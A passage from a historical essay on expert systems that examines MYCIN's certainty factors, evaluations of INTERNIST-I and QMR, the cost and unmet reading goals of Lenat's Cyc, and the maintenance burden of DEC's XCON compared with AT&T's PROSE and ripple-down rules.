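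The Stanford group knew about this problem and had partly caused it. They deliberately wrote overlapping rules so that one missing finding or rule would not spoil a diagnosis. *Major Lessons from This Work* admits that this conflicted with the independence the formula assumed, and that nothing in the program prevented it from using the same information twice. Such reuse could exaggerate the program's confidence in a diagnosis, so rule writers had to compensate by hand, for instance by putting related findings into a single rule.

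For some years the arithmetic could also err in the other direction. MYCIN ignored any finding with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less, to spare the doctor pointless questions. In the original version, eight or nine rules supporting an organism could raise its certainty factor to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, and MYCIN would stop considering the organism. Around 1977 the group adopted a new formula for conflicting evidence, which leaves the same organism at 0.99.

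The numbers also mixed likelihood with danger. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, describes a rule that gave extra weight to Pseudomonas in burned patients because the organism often kills and resists most common antibiotics. Both danger and likelihood are reasons to treat a patient, but a doctor who saw a high number couldn't tell which had produced it.

### Tests of the numbers

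The group's main defence was that MYCIN gave good advice anyway. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper checked how much the exact certainty factors mattered. They rounded the factor on every rule to a coarser scale and reran the ten meningitis cases from MYCIN's formal evaluation. On a scale with five intervals, for example, every factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

| Intervals on the scale | Cases with different organisms | Of these, cases with different treatment too | Cases with the same organisms |
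|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

MYCIN recommended its original treatment in seven out of ten cases even when its certainty factors were limited to 0, 0.5 and 1. One drug often works against many organisms, so the program could reach a different conclusion about the organism and still choose the same drug. Many conclusions also rested on a single rule, so the formula for combining certainty factors was not used.

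Victor Yu, who developed the meningitis rules, had disputed in 1976 that MYCIN was insensitive to its certainty factors. He used factors as low as 0.05 and relied on several weak rules adding up to more than 0.2. A colleague, Jan Aikins, worried that a doctor in Boston might not be able to add a meningitis rule without disrupting Yu's system. The ten cases tested in 1979 were all meningitis cases, so they are evidence against Yu's view, although the sample is small. Clancey and Cooper changed only the factors, not the formula for combining them, and used cases from MYCIN's own field. Their test therefore shows that experts didn't need to choose carefully between 0.7 and 0.8, but not how MYCIN would do on unfamiliar cases.

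MYCIN's designers had defined a certainty factor as the fraction of the gap between a hypothesis's current probability and 1 that a piece of evidence closes, or, for contrary evidence, the fraction of the gap between that probability and 0. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) proves that under this definition, the result depends on the order of the evidence. In Heckerman's example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4, and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the contrary evidence comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's formula for combining factors gave the same result in either order, so it could not have followed from the definition.

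He then found a definition that does fit, in which a favourable certainty factor equals 1 minus the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With this definition, MYCIN's formula amounts to multiplying the likelihood ratios. For example, factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2, whose product, 5, converts back to a factor of 0.8. This multiplication is valid under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

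With more than two competing hypotheses, evidence almost never meets that condition. Heckerman and Horvitz (1988), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, use three urns to explain why. One holds only white balls, one only black balls, and one an equal mixture. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, putting each back. A black ball on the first draw does not support the mixed urn, because a black ball is just as likely if the urn is one of the other two. But a black ball after a white one proves that the urn is the mixed one. A rule leading from "black ball" to "mixed urn" should have a strength of 0 on the first draw and 1 after a white ball, so no fixed number is right for both cases.

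This undermined one of the main attractions of rules, that an engineer could add or delete one without worrying about the rest. That works when rules hold with certainty, but when conclusions are uncertain, the right strength for a rule depends on what else the program has already established. The MYCIN group eventually agreed that its theoretical justification for certainty factors was flawed, and described them as a set of heuristics.

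Some researchers still doubted that any of this mattered in a large working system. Heckerman tested this in the late 1980s on Pathfinder, a program covering 51 diseases of the lymph nodes. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, he gave three methods the same probabilities, all from one pathologist, and compared their diagnoses on 24 cases with those the pathologist's own judgements favoured. A simple use of Bayes' theorem matched in 17 cases, as did a method that multiplied likelihood ratios, much as MYCIN in effect did. The third method, which came from a different theory but used exactly MYCIN's formula for favourable evidence, matched in only 12. Heckerman calculated, based on how bad the pathologist considered each possible misdiagnosis, that using the third method instead of Bayes' theorem was like accepting an extra 1 in 100 risk of death.

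The formula could therefore do serious damage in one design while its faults hardly showed in another. The same pathologist supplied the knowledge and graded the answers, and Heckerman warned against extending the result to other fields. He had also dropped two of his original 26 cases. In both, the simple Bayesian method gave every disease a probability of zero, and the pathologist also found the observations confusing. Better arithmetic could not help with a case that matched nothing in the knowledge base, though the zeros at least gave a clear warning of the problem.

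### INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult cases

Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-I, an internal medicine program whose main expert was Myers, on 19 cases from Massachusetts General Hospital (*INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, 1982). The New England Journal of Medicine had published the cases as diagnostic exercises, in which an invited physician discusses a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the findings, so the researchers could compare the program with both the hospital's clinicians and the expert discussants. Of the patients' 43 confirmed diagnoses, INTERNIST-I made 25, the clinicians 28 and the discussants 35.

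On cases chosen for their difficulty, the program missed 18 diagnoses, only three more than the hospital's own doctors. Its developers still judged it too unreliable for clinical use. Several of its faults came from limits on what it could represent, so adding more diseases would not have fixed them. It could not reason about where in the body a problem was or the order in which findings had appeared, and it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause.

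Later programs had similar trouble. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) reports a test of four commercial products, including QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-I. Ten experts summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program listed the correct diagnosis in between 52 and 71 percent of the cases. Someone first had to enter each case in the vocabulary the developer supplied, so a person did part of the interpretation before the program began.

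### When a human check is enough

Defenders of expert systems could reply that a narrow program need not fail gracefully if a competent person checks its output. McCarthy largely agreed. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense if its user had some and understood the program's limitations, and he expected a physician to realise that the cholera patient needed more than tetracycline. The specialists he consulted disagreed about whether doctors could safely use MYCIN. Some saw no problem as long as somebody kept it up to date, while others thought it was far from usable because it did not indicate its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of regarding their users as idiots.

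Xerox built Pride, a program for designing copier parts, as an engineer's assistant because its builders assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing. If a design broke a constraint and Pride's stored advice led to no acceptable change, the program prompted the engineer for guidance. The engineer knew the subject and could reject a bad design before anyone built it.

People who consult a program because they lack expertise can still catch its lapses of common sense, but they are much less likely to catch its lapses of expertise. The Stanford group had built MYCIN partly because physicians frequently made mistakes in choosing antibiotics. Any doctor can see that a cholera patient is losing fluid, but may be unable to see that MYCIN has counted one laboratory finding twice and put the wrong organism at the top of its list.

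Friedman (1999), a later trial, tested doctors working with such programs. In it, 216 faculty physicians, residents and senior medical students worked on difficult cases, first alone and then with either QMR or a similar program called ILIAD. They listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5 percent of cases before consulting the program and in 45.4 percent afterwards, so the programs helped, but the lists still lacked the right answer more than half the time. The trial did not separately test how well doctors spot bad advice, though they evidently could not make up for everything the programs lacked.

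If a doctor has to supply the common sense, MYCIN's good results come from the doctor and the program together. That is enough for a useful product, but it is much weaker support for a claim of general AI, which requires a program that can work without the doctor. Lenat began Cyc to put the missing common sense into the machine.

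## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Lenat ran Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American industrial consortium meant to compete with Japan's Fifth Generation project. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) attributed the difficulty of building large programs to brittleness and the labour of entering knowledge. They thought a large store of general knowledge would reduce both. This was the most direct general AI claim of the period, because Lenat specified what was missing, how much of it there was and how long it would take to supply.

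### Why the system was supposed to start learning by reading

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* starts with the brittleness of expert systems, which fail abruptly outside their specialties. People fail less abruptly because they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then experience with the same manufacturer's products, and finally try switching the thing off and on. People also draw analogies from distant fields, as when a doctor treats an infection like an invading army and tries to contain it. Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis was that dealing intelligently with unexpected situations requires both abilities. They considered the evidence for it strong, though weaker than the evidence for the importance of specialist knowledge.

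They did not think a program could acquire this breadth by itself. Lenat had built two programs, AM and Eurisko, that searched for new concepts in mathematics and other fields. Both made discoveries and then stalled, which he attributed to how little knowledge they started with. If a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn quickly, people have to enter that initial knowledge by hand.

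The next step is to compare how fast people can add knowledge to the system with how fast a program can add it by reading. Let K be the amount of knowledge in the system. People add to it at a roughly constant rate, h. The program adds to it at a rate r(K), which is close to zero at first because almost every sentence depends on facts the program lacks. As K grows, the program understands more sentences and r(K) rises. When r(K) passes h, reading becomes the faster method, and from then on everything the program learns helps it learn more.

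This requires r(K) to reach h at some achievable size. If reading is hard for reasons other than missing facts, r(K) could level off below h, and people would have to keep typing. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that only building the system would show the shape of these curves.

They thought an adult's common knowledge came to about a million frames, where a frame is a record of one concept with slots for its properties. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, at 30 frames each, gives 900,000. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, got 800,000 by assuming four new long-term memories an hour over 200,000 hours of growing up. They guessed that Cyc would need between 20 and 50 percent of the million. They reasoned that a listener who must recognise 30 percent of the concepts a speaker draws on needs about 30 percent of all concepts, if the useful ones are evenly spread. They admitted they had no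 data on that. None of these numbers measures how well a program with a given number of frames can read, so the predicted take-off point was largely a guess. The budget was about 200 person-years and $50 million over a decade.

In a magazine profile excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, Lenat recalls giving the project a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, which is lower than the paper suggests.

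### Assertions, contexts and an inference

Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, entering what the writer had assumed readers already knew. If an article mentions that smelters consume coke to turn ore into metal, a reader can tell that coke and ore are each worth less than the metal. The team would enter that, and then the more general rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs. To save typing, they often copied the record of a similar concept and edited it. They hoped Cyc would eventually do some of this editing by analogy. If the record for a bacterium had a slot for the drugs that kill it, for example, Cyc might propose a slot for the weapons that work against an enemy soldier.

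Around 1990 the team replaced frames with a formal language called CycL. Its basic unit is the assertion, a single statement in logical form. Lenat and Feigenbaum had used a pair of sentences to illustrate the problem of reading: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Neither sentence mentions that Wellington outlived Napoleon, but any reader can tell. In a simplified version of Cyc's notation, the text yields two assertions:

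- D is a death, and Napoleon is the person who dies in D.
- D saddened Wellington.

Three rules, invented here for illustration, supply the common sense:

- If an event saddened a person, then that person learned of it.
- If a person learned of an event, then that person was alive after it.
- If a person was alive after someone else's death, then the first person outlived the second.

The engine applies the rules in turn and concludes that Wellington outlived Napoleon. Because the death has its own label, D, the team can add its place and date without changing how Cyc represents dying. The logic is easy, but producing the assertion that D saddened Wellington is harder, because the text doesn't include the cause of his sadness and the program must infer it before it can apply any rule.

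Most assertions in Cyc are true only by default, so a more specific one can override them. For example, the assertion that penguins don't fly overrides the assertion that birds do. This deals with some of the unstated conditions that had caused errors in expert systems, although somebody still has to enter each exception.

Every assertion also belongs to a context, which Cyc's builders call a microtheory. Napoleon can be alive in 1830 in the context for a novel where he escapes to America, without contradicting the context for real history. Both contexts can inherit the same general facts about ships and weather. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a single consistent account of the world was unnecessary and probably impossible, and pointed out that physics had progressed for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light. But contexts made it slower to enter knowledge, and in a 2010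 study of a research version of Cyc, outside researchers found that choosing the right one could take a trained person several minutes.

A large store of assertions also makes inference slow. In the *Douglas Lenat* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat said that formal logic had answered whether a machine could draw the right conclusions, and that whether it could do so quickly enough was a separate question. His team eventually wrote more than 1,000 specialised reasoning modules, and in 2010 it switched off the most general engine because Cyc ran faster without it. This is some evidence against the 1987 hypothesis that knowledge was the only thing missing, although writing the modules took a lot of work rather than a scientific breakthrough.

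### What Cyc cost

Published accounts of Cyc's staffing and cost disagree widely. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, says Lenat started in 1983 and received 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) says the project started in 1984 and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years over its whole life. The difference in dates is minor, since Lenat had decided by 1983 that the project was possible and his own reports count the work from 1984.

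The $500 million is hard to believe. Lenat (1995), in a progress report also called *CYC*, put the effort since 1984 at 100 person-years, an average of about nine people over 11 years. A staff of 400 would have done that much work in three months, and $500 million would come to $5 million per person-year. Haigh's figures may describe the whole of MCC, where Cyc was one of several projects.

Liu's figure of $200 million is better supported, though unaudited. Liu assembled it from numbers released by Lenat and Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s. It works out at $100,000 per person-year. The total of 2,000 person-years between 1984 and 2022 implies an average staff of about 53, which is plausible for a firm that reported between 50 and 200 employees. The $200 million is also consistent with a reported total of $60 million by 2002. On these figures, Cyc used about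 four times the money and ten times the labour that Lenat and Feigenbaum had budgeted.

### The predictions and the results

| Year | Reported size and effort | What Lenat's team expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Early stages of manual entry | Under a million frames would be enough, and would take about a decade |
| 1990 | Conversion to a new formal language | Reading takes over by 1995 |
| 1995 | 100,000 concepts, 1 million axioms, 100 person-years | Cyc learns by reading within ten years |
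| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | Internet volunteers help it reach 100 million by 2007 |
| 2016 | 15 million rules | Most of what remains to be added is specialist knowledge |
| 2022 | 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years | – |

Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha also predicted in 1989 that by about 2000 nobody would consider having a computer without Cyc on it. That didn't happen, and neither did the take-off. In 2023, the year Lenat died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked every axiom by hand before it went into Cyc.

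Cyc fell short even though it acquired the expected amount of knowledge. A 1991 article about the project put the break-even point at about 10 million facts, and Cyc had passed that when *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a Wired profile of Lenat, reported 15 million rules. If reading had replaced manual entry, the amount added per person should have risen enormously. The team entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995, and about 15,000 per person-year from then until 2022. These are crude averages, since some staff wrote software or worked for clients, but they show no such rise. They also show that common sense was fairly quick to write down. Ten thousand axioms a year is about 200 a week, compared with Michie's two rules a week for expert systems, although a typical assertion is much simpler than a diagnostic rule.

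Cyc failed at reading. In 2006 Cycorp researchers described a system that translated English into CycL and used Cyc's existing knowledge to verify the results. Human reviewers judged about half of its output correct. At that error rate a person has to check everything, so the system can't read much faster than the person can check its output. Unchecked mistakes would also become part of the knowledge the system uses to interpret later sentences. By 2023 Lenat and Marcus accepted that chatbots trained on large amounts of text often interpreted English better than Cyc did.

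### What Cyc's defenders say

Cyc found paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system at the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors type a request for patients who had developed a bacterial infection after a particular heart operation. The program was meant to find them and show its reasoning. Lenat later reported that the clinic's work needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions used to answer its queries were already in Cyc. Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems.

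The 95 percent suggests that general knowledge was reusable, as Lenat had argued. But it is the company's own figure, and nobody published a comparison with a database program written for the clinic. The doctors also phrased their requests in restricted English, then chose among interpretations the program offered. Former employees, writing anonymously on an internet forum, suspected that some clients would have done better with purpose-built software, because so much of the work on each project was specific to that client.

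Defenders can also point to Cyc's influence. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Guha, who later worked at Google, says that techniques rooted in Cyc, including its ways of representing context, have affected most people's lives. This influence is a good reason to have funded the research, but it has little to do with whether the system would learn to read.

Money is a weaker excuse. Lenat estimated in 2005 that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding went toward the work it needed to do, while the rest went toward whatever customers wanted. But half of 2,000 person-years is still 1,000, five times the original estimate.

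A further defence is that the usual tests miss what Cyc does best. Lenat stressed long chains of explicit reasoning that a person can inspect, and a test that scores only short answers would hardly capture these. Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who has long worked on common-sense reasoning, had a fair reply in 2016, suggesting that Cycorp choose its own task, as IBM had done when it built Watson to play the quiz show Jeopardy!, and demonstrate something Cyc clearly did well. He also reported that most AI researchers, including many who work on representing knowledge, regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure".

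### What nobody could check

Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that outsiders could hardly judge Cyc, though both were sympathetic to logic-based AI. Nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its contents or abilities, and it was unclear how much of it concerned common sense rather than specialised subjects such as medical records or terrorism. Cycorp released a partial version, OpenCyc, but withdrew it in 2017.

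This secrecy left Lenat's original hypothesis about brittleness untested in public. The obvious experiment would be to run an expert system on unfamiliar cases with and without Cyc and count the failures. It could show, for example, whether a medical program connected to Cyc does better than MYCIN on McCarthy's cholera patient. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so Cyc's history is poor evidence for or against the idea that written-down common sense cures brittleness.

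Cyc is much better evidence on learning by reading. Lenat's team supplied more knowledge than it had said would be needed, and the system still did not teach itself. That counts heavily against the 1987 plan, but it doesn't show why the system didn't learn. Liu suspects that much of what sentences mean can't be translated into a language like CycL. The cause could also have been poor translation software, or the team may have entered the wrong facts. A defender could still claim that Cyc needed more knowledge, but that claim can't be tested if the amount required keeps rising. The team had once talked about 10 million facts, and by 2001 it was talking about 100 million assertions.

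Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that a useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, and sees how to encode and use it as the open question. Some researchers still want to build a successor to Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *A community-driven vision for a new knowledge resource for AI*, call the lack of verifiable, general-purpose and widely available knowledge "a critical deficiency in AI infrastructure". Their examples include robots that lack the world knowledge to plan and false claims that only human experts can catch. Drawing on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, they propose an open engineering framework in which contributors follow shared conventions and people use modules of knowledge in practical applications. Outsiders could test these modules one at a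 time, which they could never do with Cyc.

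## The cost of keeping rules up to date

XCON's rules described DEC's computers, which changed constantly, whereas most of what Cyc's team entered will stay true for a long time. Maintaining an expert system means correcting, updating and extending it after it goes into use. Polit, who worked at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Few builders of expert systems had done any maintenance. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a program that turned astronomers' proposals into detailed observing parameters. The Hubble team called it one of very few rule-based expert systems to enter operation. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted over a thousand profitable expert systems that year, so the team was presumably thinking only of large ones. XCON was a large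 system that ran every day, and its maintainers wrote about it.

### From 750 rules to 6,200

DEC received XCON from Carnegie Mellon in 1980 with about 750 rules, and soon found that it could not run the program unchanged. Most members of its new maintenance group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and according to Polit none of them knew the programming language McDermott had used. The people who would change the rules took about three months to become proficient in the language that replaced it. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain XCON by itself.

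DEC then had the same trouble with XSEL, a program that helped sales staff put together orders for XCON to configure. XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, so DEC had to train more people. It eventually set up a training program that took about a year, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

Polit's article from the winter of 1984–85 gives XCON's size as 2,500 rules, but that figure probably dates from the 1983 conference talk on which he based the article. XCON had about 2,000 rules in 1982 and already had 3,300 in November 1983, according to a 1984 paper by McDermott and Judith Bachant of DEC, as cited in KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*.

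| Date | Rules in XCON | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 750 | DEC begins regular use |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 | DEC staff take over maintenance |
| 1982 | About 2,000 | XCON's range grows to include more VAX models and a PDP-11 |
| November 1983 | About 3,300 | XCON can configure every DEC system that sells in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

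Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM puts XCON's first release at 480 rules. He counted only the configuration rules in McDermott's 1980 paper, leaving out 292 others that held more general knowledge the program needed to use the configuration rules. DEC's later totals appear to include both kinds, so the growth is best measured from about 750 rules. On that basis, XCON grew roughly eightfold by 1987, compared with thirteenfold if the starting point is 480.

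The 1987 figures come from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), which reported that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Half of its 6,200 rules, or 3,100, changed each year, which is about 12 every working day.

### Why one change could upset other rules

In a conventional program, one part usually calls another by name, so a programmer can trace what a change will affect. XCON's rules did not refer to each other and interacted only through a shared working memory, which held the customer's order and the partly finished configuration. Each rule tested the contents of this memory and, when it fired, added, changed or removed items that other rules might test for.

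This made some extensions easy. In late 1980 Carnegie Mellon added about 100 rules for customers who ordered many nearly identical computers and wanted them configured in a particular way. When a customer's special requirement applied, a new rule altered the working memory so that the configuration would meet it, and the ordinary rules then ran as usual. McDermott reported that the existing rules needed virtually no changes. But anyone who later read one of those rules would find no sign that another rule might already have altered the facts it tested.

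The order of firing caused a less obvious problem. Several rules often matched at once, and the engine had to choose one. R1 relied heavily on a "special case" strategy: if one rule matched all the facts that another matched, plus at least one more, the engine fired the more specific rule. Take two invented rules for placing disk drives:

- Rule A: If a drive has no place yet and a cabinet has room, then put the drive in the highest free position.
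- Rule B: If a drive has no place yet, a cabinet has room, and a note on the order marks the drive as heavy, then put the drive in the lowest free position.

Both rules match a heavy drive. Rule B uses both of Rule A's facts and one more, so the engine fires Rule B and the drive goes at the bottom. Later, a maintainer learns that every drive needs a power outlet and adds a condition to Rule A that an outlet is free. The condition is correct, but Rule A now uses a fact that Rule B does not, so neither rule is a special case of the other. The engine has to choose between them some other way and may put the heavy drive at the top. Editing only Rule A can therefore cause mistakes in cases that Rule B used to handle, because nobody had written down that Rule B should take priority.

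Yen, Juang and MacGregor's *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (1991) called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and attributed much of the difficulty to rules whose purpose nobody had properly specified. In their language, CLASP, each rule calls a named operation, and the engineer states how the program should choose among the ways of carrying it out. For example, the engineer can specify that an operation for displaying a car's status shows every matching warning, so that a warning about tyre pressure doesn't prevent one about brake fluid from appearing. However, they were promoting an alternative and relied on Soloway and colleagues for their account of XCON, so their paper is not independent evidence of how difficult XCON was to maintain.

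The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. Among 6,200 rules there are 6,200 × 6,199 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 19.2 million. If DEC could have split the rules into 100 independent groups of 62, maintainers would have had 1,891 pairs to consider in each group, or about 189,000 in total, roughly a hundredth as many.

Both totals are upper bounds, and XCON was probably far below them. In his 1980 paper, McDermott calculated that on average only three rules could fire immediately after any given rule. For the 666 rules he included, that makes about 2,000 pairs in which one rule could directly follow the other, out of some 443,000 possible. His count misses some interactions, because a rule can change a fact that another rule tests hundreds of steps later. Even so, a rule about cable lengths and a rule about memory boards would seldom have affected each other.

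McDermott grouped R1's rules by subtask from the start, but only as a convention among the programmers. The language did not enforce any grouping, and the engine considered every rule on every cycle.

### RIME

After the 1980 rewrite, McDermott warned that adding knowledge bit by bit would probably make a knowledge base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand, and he expected that R1 would need rewriting more than once. DEC responded with RIME, a new rule language and a method of programming in it, and used it to write a successor to XCON called XCON-in-RIME.

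DEC's knowledge of its own products had become too complex for any one person to maintain. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that DEC therefore divided the rules into modules, so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. If Rules A and B belonged to a module for placing drives, a maintainer who changed Rule A would at least know where to look for other rules the change might affect. DEC also hoped that RIME would help it develop a tool to collect configuration knowledge, which could not be designed until DEC better understood how XCON configured computers.

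While DEC was still writing XCON-in-RIME, Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it would be to maintain, so they were judging its potential without years of repairs to compare. One of them, Bachant, worked for DEC. Companies rarely rewrite a program that works satisfactorily, so the paper is good evidence that DEC considered the old structure a serious problem, but much weaker evidence that the new one solved it.

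### What DEC paid and what it saved

By 1989, according to Haigh, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. He cites Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), DEC's own account of a decade's work. O'Connor had been R1's main sponsor in the company since 1979.

Middlesex University's notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, put XCON's savings at $25 million a year. Haigh reports that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system. Neither source shows how the savings were calculated, and it is unclear whether DEC had already subtracted the cost of maintenance.

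The savings still look large compared with the cost of the staff. If each of the 59 people cost DEC $100,000 a year including overheads, which is only a guess, the total would be $5.9 million, less than a quarter of the lower savings estimate. That leaves out computers, the engineers who explained new products, and the experts who checked XCON's output. Even if those tripled the bill to $17.7 million, XCON would have paid for itself.

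DEC's staffing figures also suggest that the work of maintaining rules grew roughly in proportion to their number. In late 1980, eight members of DEC's group maintained rules or collected data on components, and XCON had about 850 rules, or about 106 per person. Dividing the 6,200 rules of 1987 among the 59 people of 1989 gives 105 each. If interactions between rules had made the work grow in line with the number of possible pairs, which rose more than fiftyfold, DEC would have needed over 400 people. The close match is partly a coincidence, since the 59 looked after several systems and the dates differ.

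If the 59 people had made all 3,100 changes, each would have changed about one rule a week, half the pace Michie had given for building a new knowledge base. They had other duties, so this isn't a fair measure of how long a change took, but it does show how much labour a company had to commit just to keep a finished system current.

Haigh argues that few companies could sustain this, especially when a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. DEC could afford it partly because it used XCON so much, with 80,000 orders processed by 1986. Maintenance costs depend on how often the products change, while savings depend on how often people use the program. On the same guess about salaries, a company with equally complicated products but a tenth of DEC's orders would have spent $5.9 million a year to save $2.5 million.

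### Whether upkeep sank XCON

Much of XCON's growth came from DEC's product line. XCON had about 420 component descriptions in 1979 and, according to KubeDojo, 5,500 by November 1983. Descriptions increased thirteenfold while rules increased a little over fourfold, so DEC evidently did not need a new set of rules for each new component. KubeDojo also reports that missing and incorrect rules could become rare, while missing component descriptions and product changes remained a problem.

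DEC also got better results for its money. The Middlesex notes put XCON's accuracy at 95 to 98 percent by 1986, compared with at least 76 percent in the 1979 test, even though it covered many more products by then. The corrections made in 1980 had not clearly improved accuracy, but maintenance evidently reduced errors over a longer period.

Anyone configuring DEC's computers would have had to keep up with new models, whether they did it with rules, with a conventional program or by hand. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) reports that programmers who write rule files for today's AI coding tools also have to keep revising them as their software changes. DEC had to make so many changes because its product line kept changing. Each change was so hard to make safely mainly because the rules shared a memory and the priorities among them were unwritten.

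Maintenance made XCON expensive and led DEC to rewrite it, but there is no good evidence that the cost made DEC give it up, and none of these accounts reports that it did. DEC's business declined in the 1990s, and Compaq bought the company in 1998. A program for configuring DEC's computers would have lost most of its value in that decline, even if its rules were up to date.

### Rules that were easier to change

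AT&T faced a similar problem with its telephone equipment. Wright and colleagues, who built a program called PROSE to configure it, reported in 1993 that some of the products changed almost as fast as DEC's, for which they cite a rate of 40 to 50 percent a year. PROSE stored most of its product knowledge as statements about which configurations were allowed, and the team kept these statements separate from the code that searched for a configuration.

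One of its shelves has seven slots, which hold either signal cards or monitoring cards, so one rule limits the signal cards to seven minus the number of monitoring cards. Another rule calculates the number of signal cards by dividing the number of lines by 28 and subtracting the number of common cards, which supply power and connections. Suppose a customer wants 224 lines, one common card and two monitoring cards. The calculation gives 224 ÷ 28 − 1 = 7 signal cards, but the limit is 7 − 2 = 5. PROSE reports the conflict and lets the user decide which request to drop. The order in which the engine applies the rules doesn't matter, because neither can overwrite the other's result. In XCON, by contrast, whichever of Rules A and B fired first would have placed the drive.

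PROSE also checked new knowledge for contradictions when a maintainer loaded it, and the team found that this caught many mistakes before anyone used the program. Product experts could read the rules with a little help, so they joined the programmers in checking them. Soon after the first release, AT&T made sweeping changes to the product, and the team dealt with them by changing only the knowledge base. Pricing, engineering and customer service shared it, so all three got the changes at once.

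This is good evidence that rules can stay manageable even when a product line changes rapidly. But the team was reporting on its own work, after less than three years of use, on a system it described as moderately sized. It gave no figures for maintenance staff. AT&T's experts had already been writing compatibility rules on paper, which made their knowledge unusually easy to collect. The team still hoped to build tools that would let those experts update PROSE without a programmer.

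Paul Compton and colleagues in Australia had already gone further in medicine, developing ripple-down rules for programs that add an interpretation to laboratory results. Pathologists maintained these programs themselves. When a pathologist disagrees with an interpretation, the program adds a new rule as an exception to the one that gave the wrong answer, and stores the case that prompted it.

An invented example shows why this is safer. A program has a rule that a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone means an underactive thyroid, and it has stored the case of the patient who prompted that rule. A new patient also has a high level but is already taking thyroid hormone, so the pathologist wants the report to suggest that the dose is too low. The program lists the differences between the two patients, and the pathologist selects the medication as the condition for a new rule. The program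 checks the new rule only after the original one has matched, so the new rule cannot affect a patient with a normal level. It also doesn't change the conclusion for the stored case, because that patient was not taking the hormone.

With ripple-down rules, the pathologist never has to understand the rest of the knowledge base or decide where a rule belongs. Richards explains in a review of the method that experts can focus on checking cases rather than engineering the knowledge. For each case, they give the right conclusion and pick out the features that justify it. Davis's TEIRESIAS similarly used a wrong answer to prompt a doctor for a missing rule, but pathologists used ripple-down rules in routine work. One such program, PEIRS, grew to about 2,000 rules at a Sydney hospital.

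With this method, however, an exception applies only under the rule to which the program attached it, so the expert may have to enter the same knowledge again wherever the same mistake occurs. The method also works best where an expert can judge one conclusion at a time. In 1979, XCON fired about a thousand rules on a typical order, and a module in the wrong slot could result from a choice made hundreds of steps earlier. An expert could see the mistake in the finished diagram but would still need someone to find the rule that had caused it.

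## Why working systems were abandoned and their suppliers failed

DEC paid to keep XCON current because it used the program every day. Doctors, by contrast, never used MYCIN in routine care, even though it did at least as well as specialists in one of the few formal tests of any expert system by the end of the 1970s.

### MYCIN's blinded test

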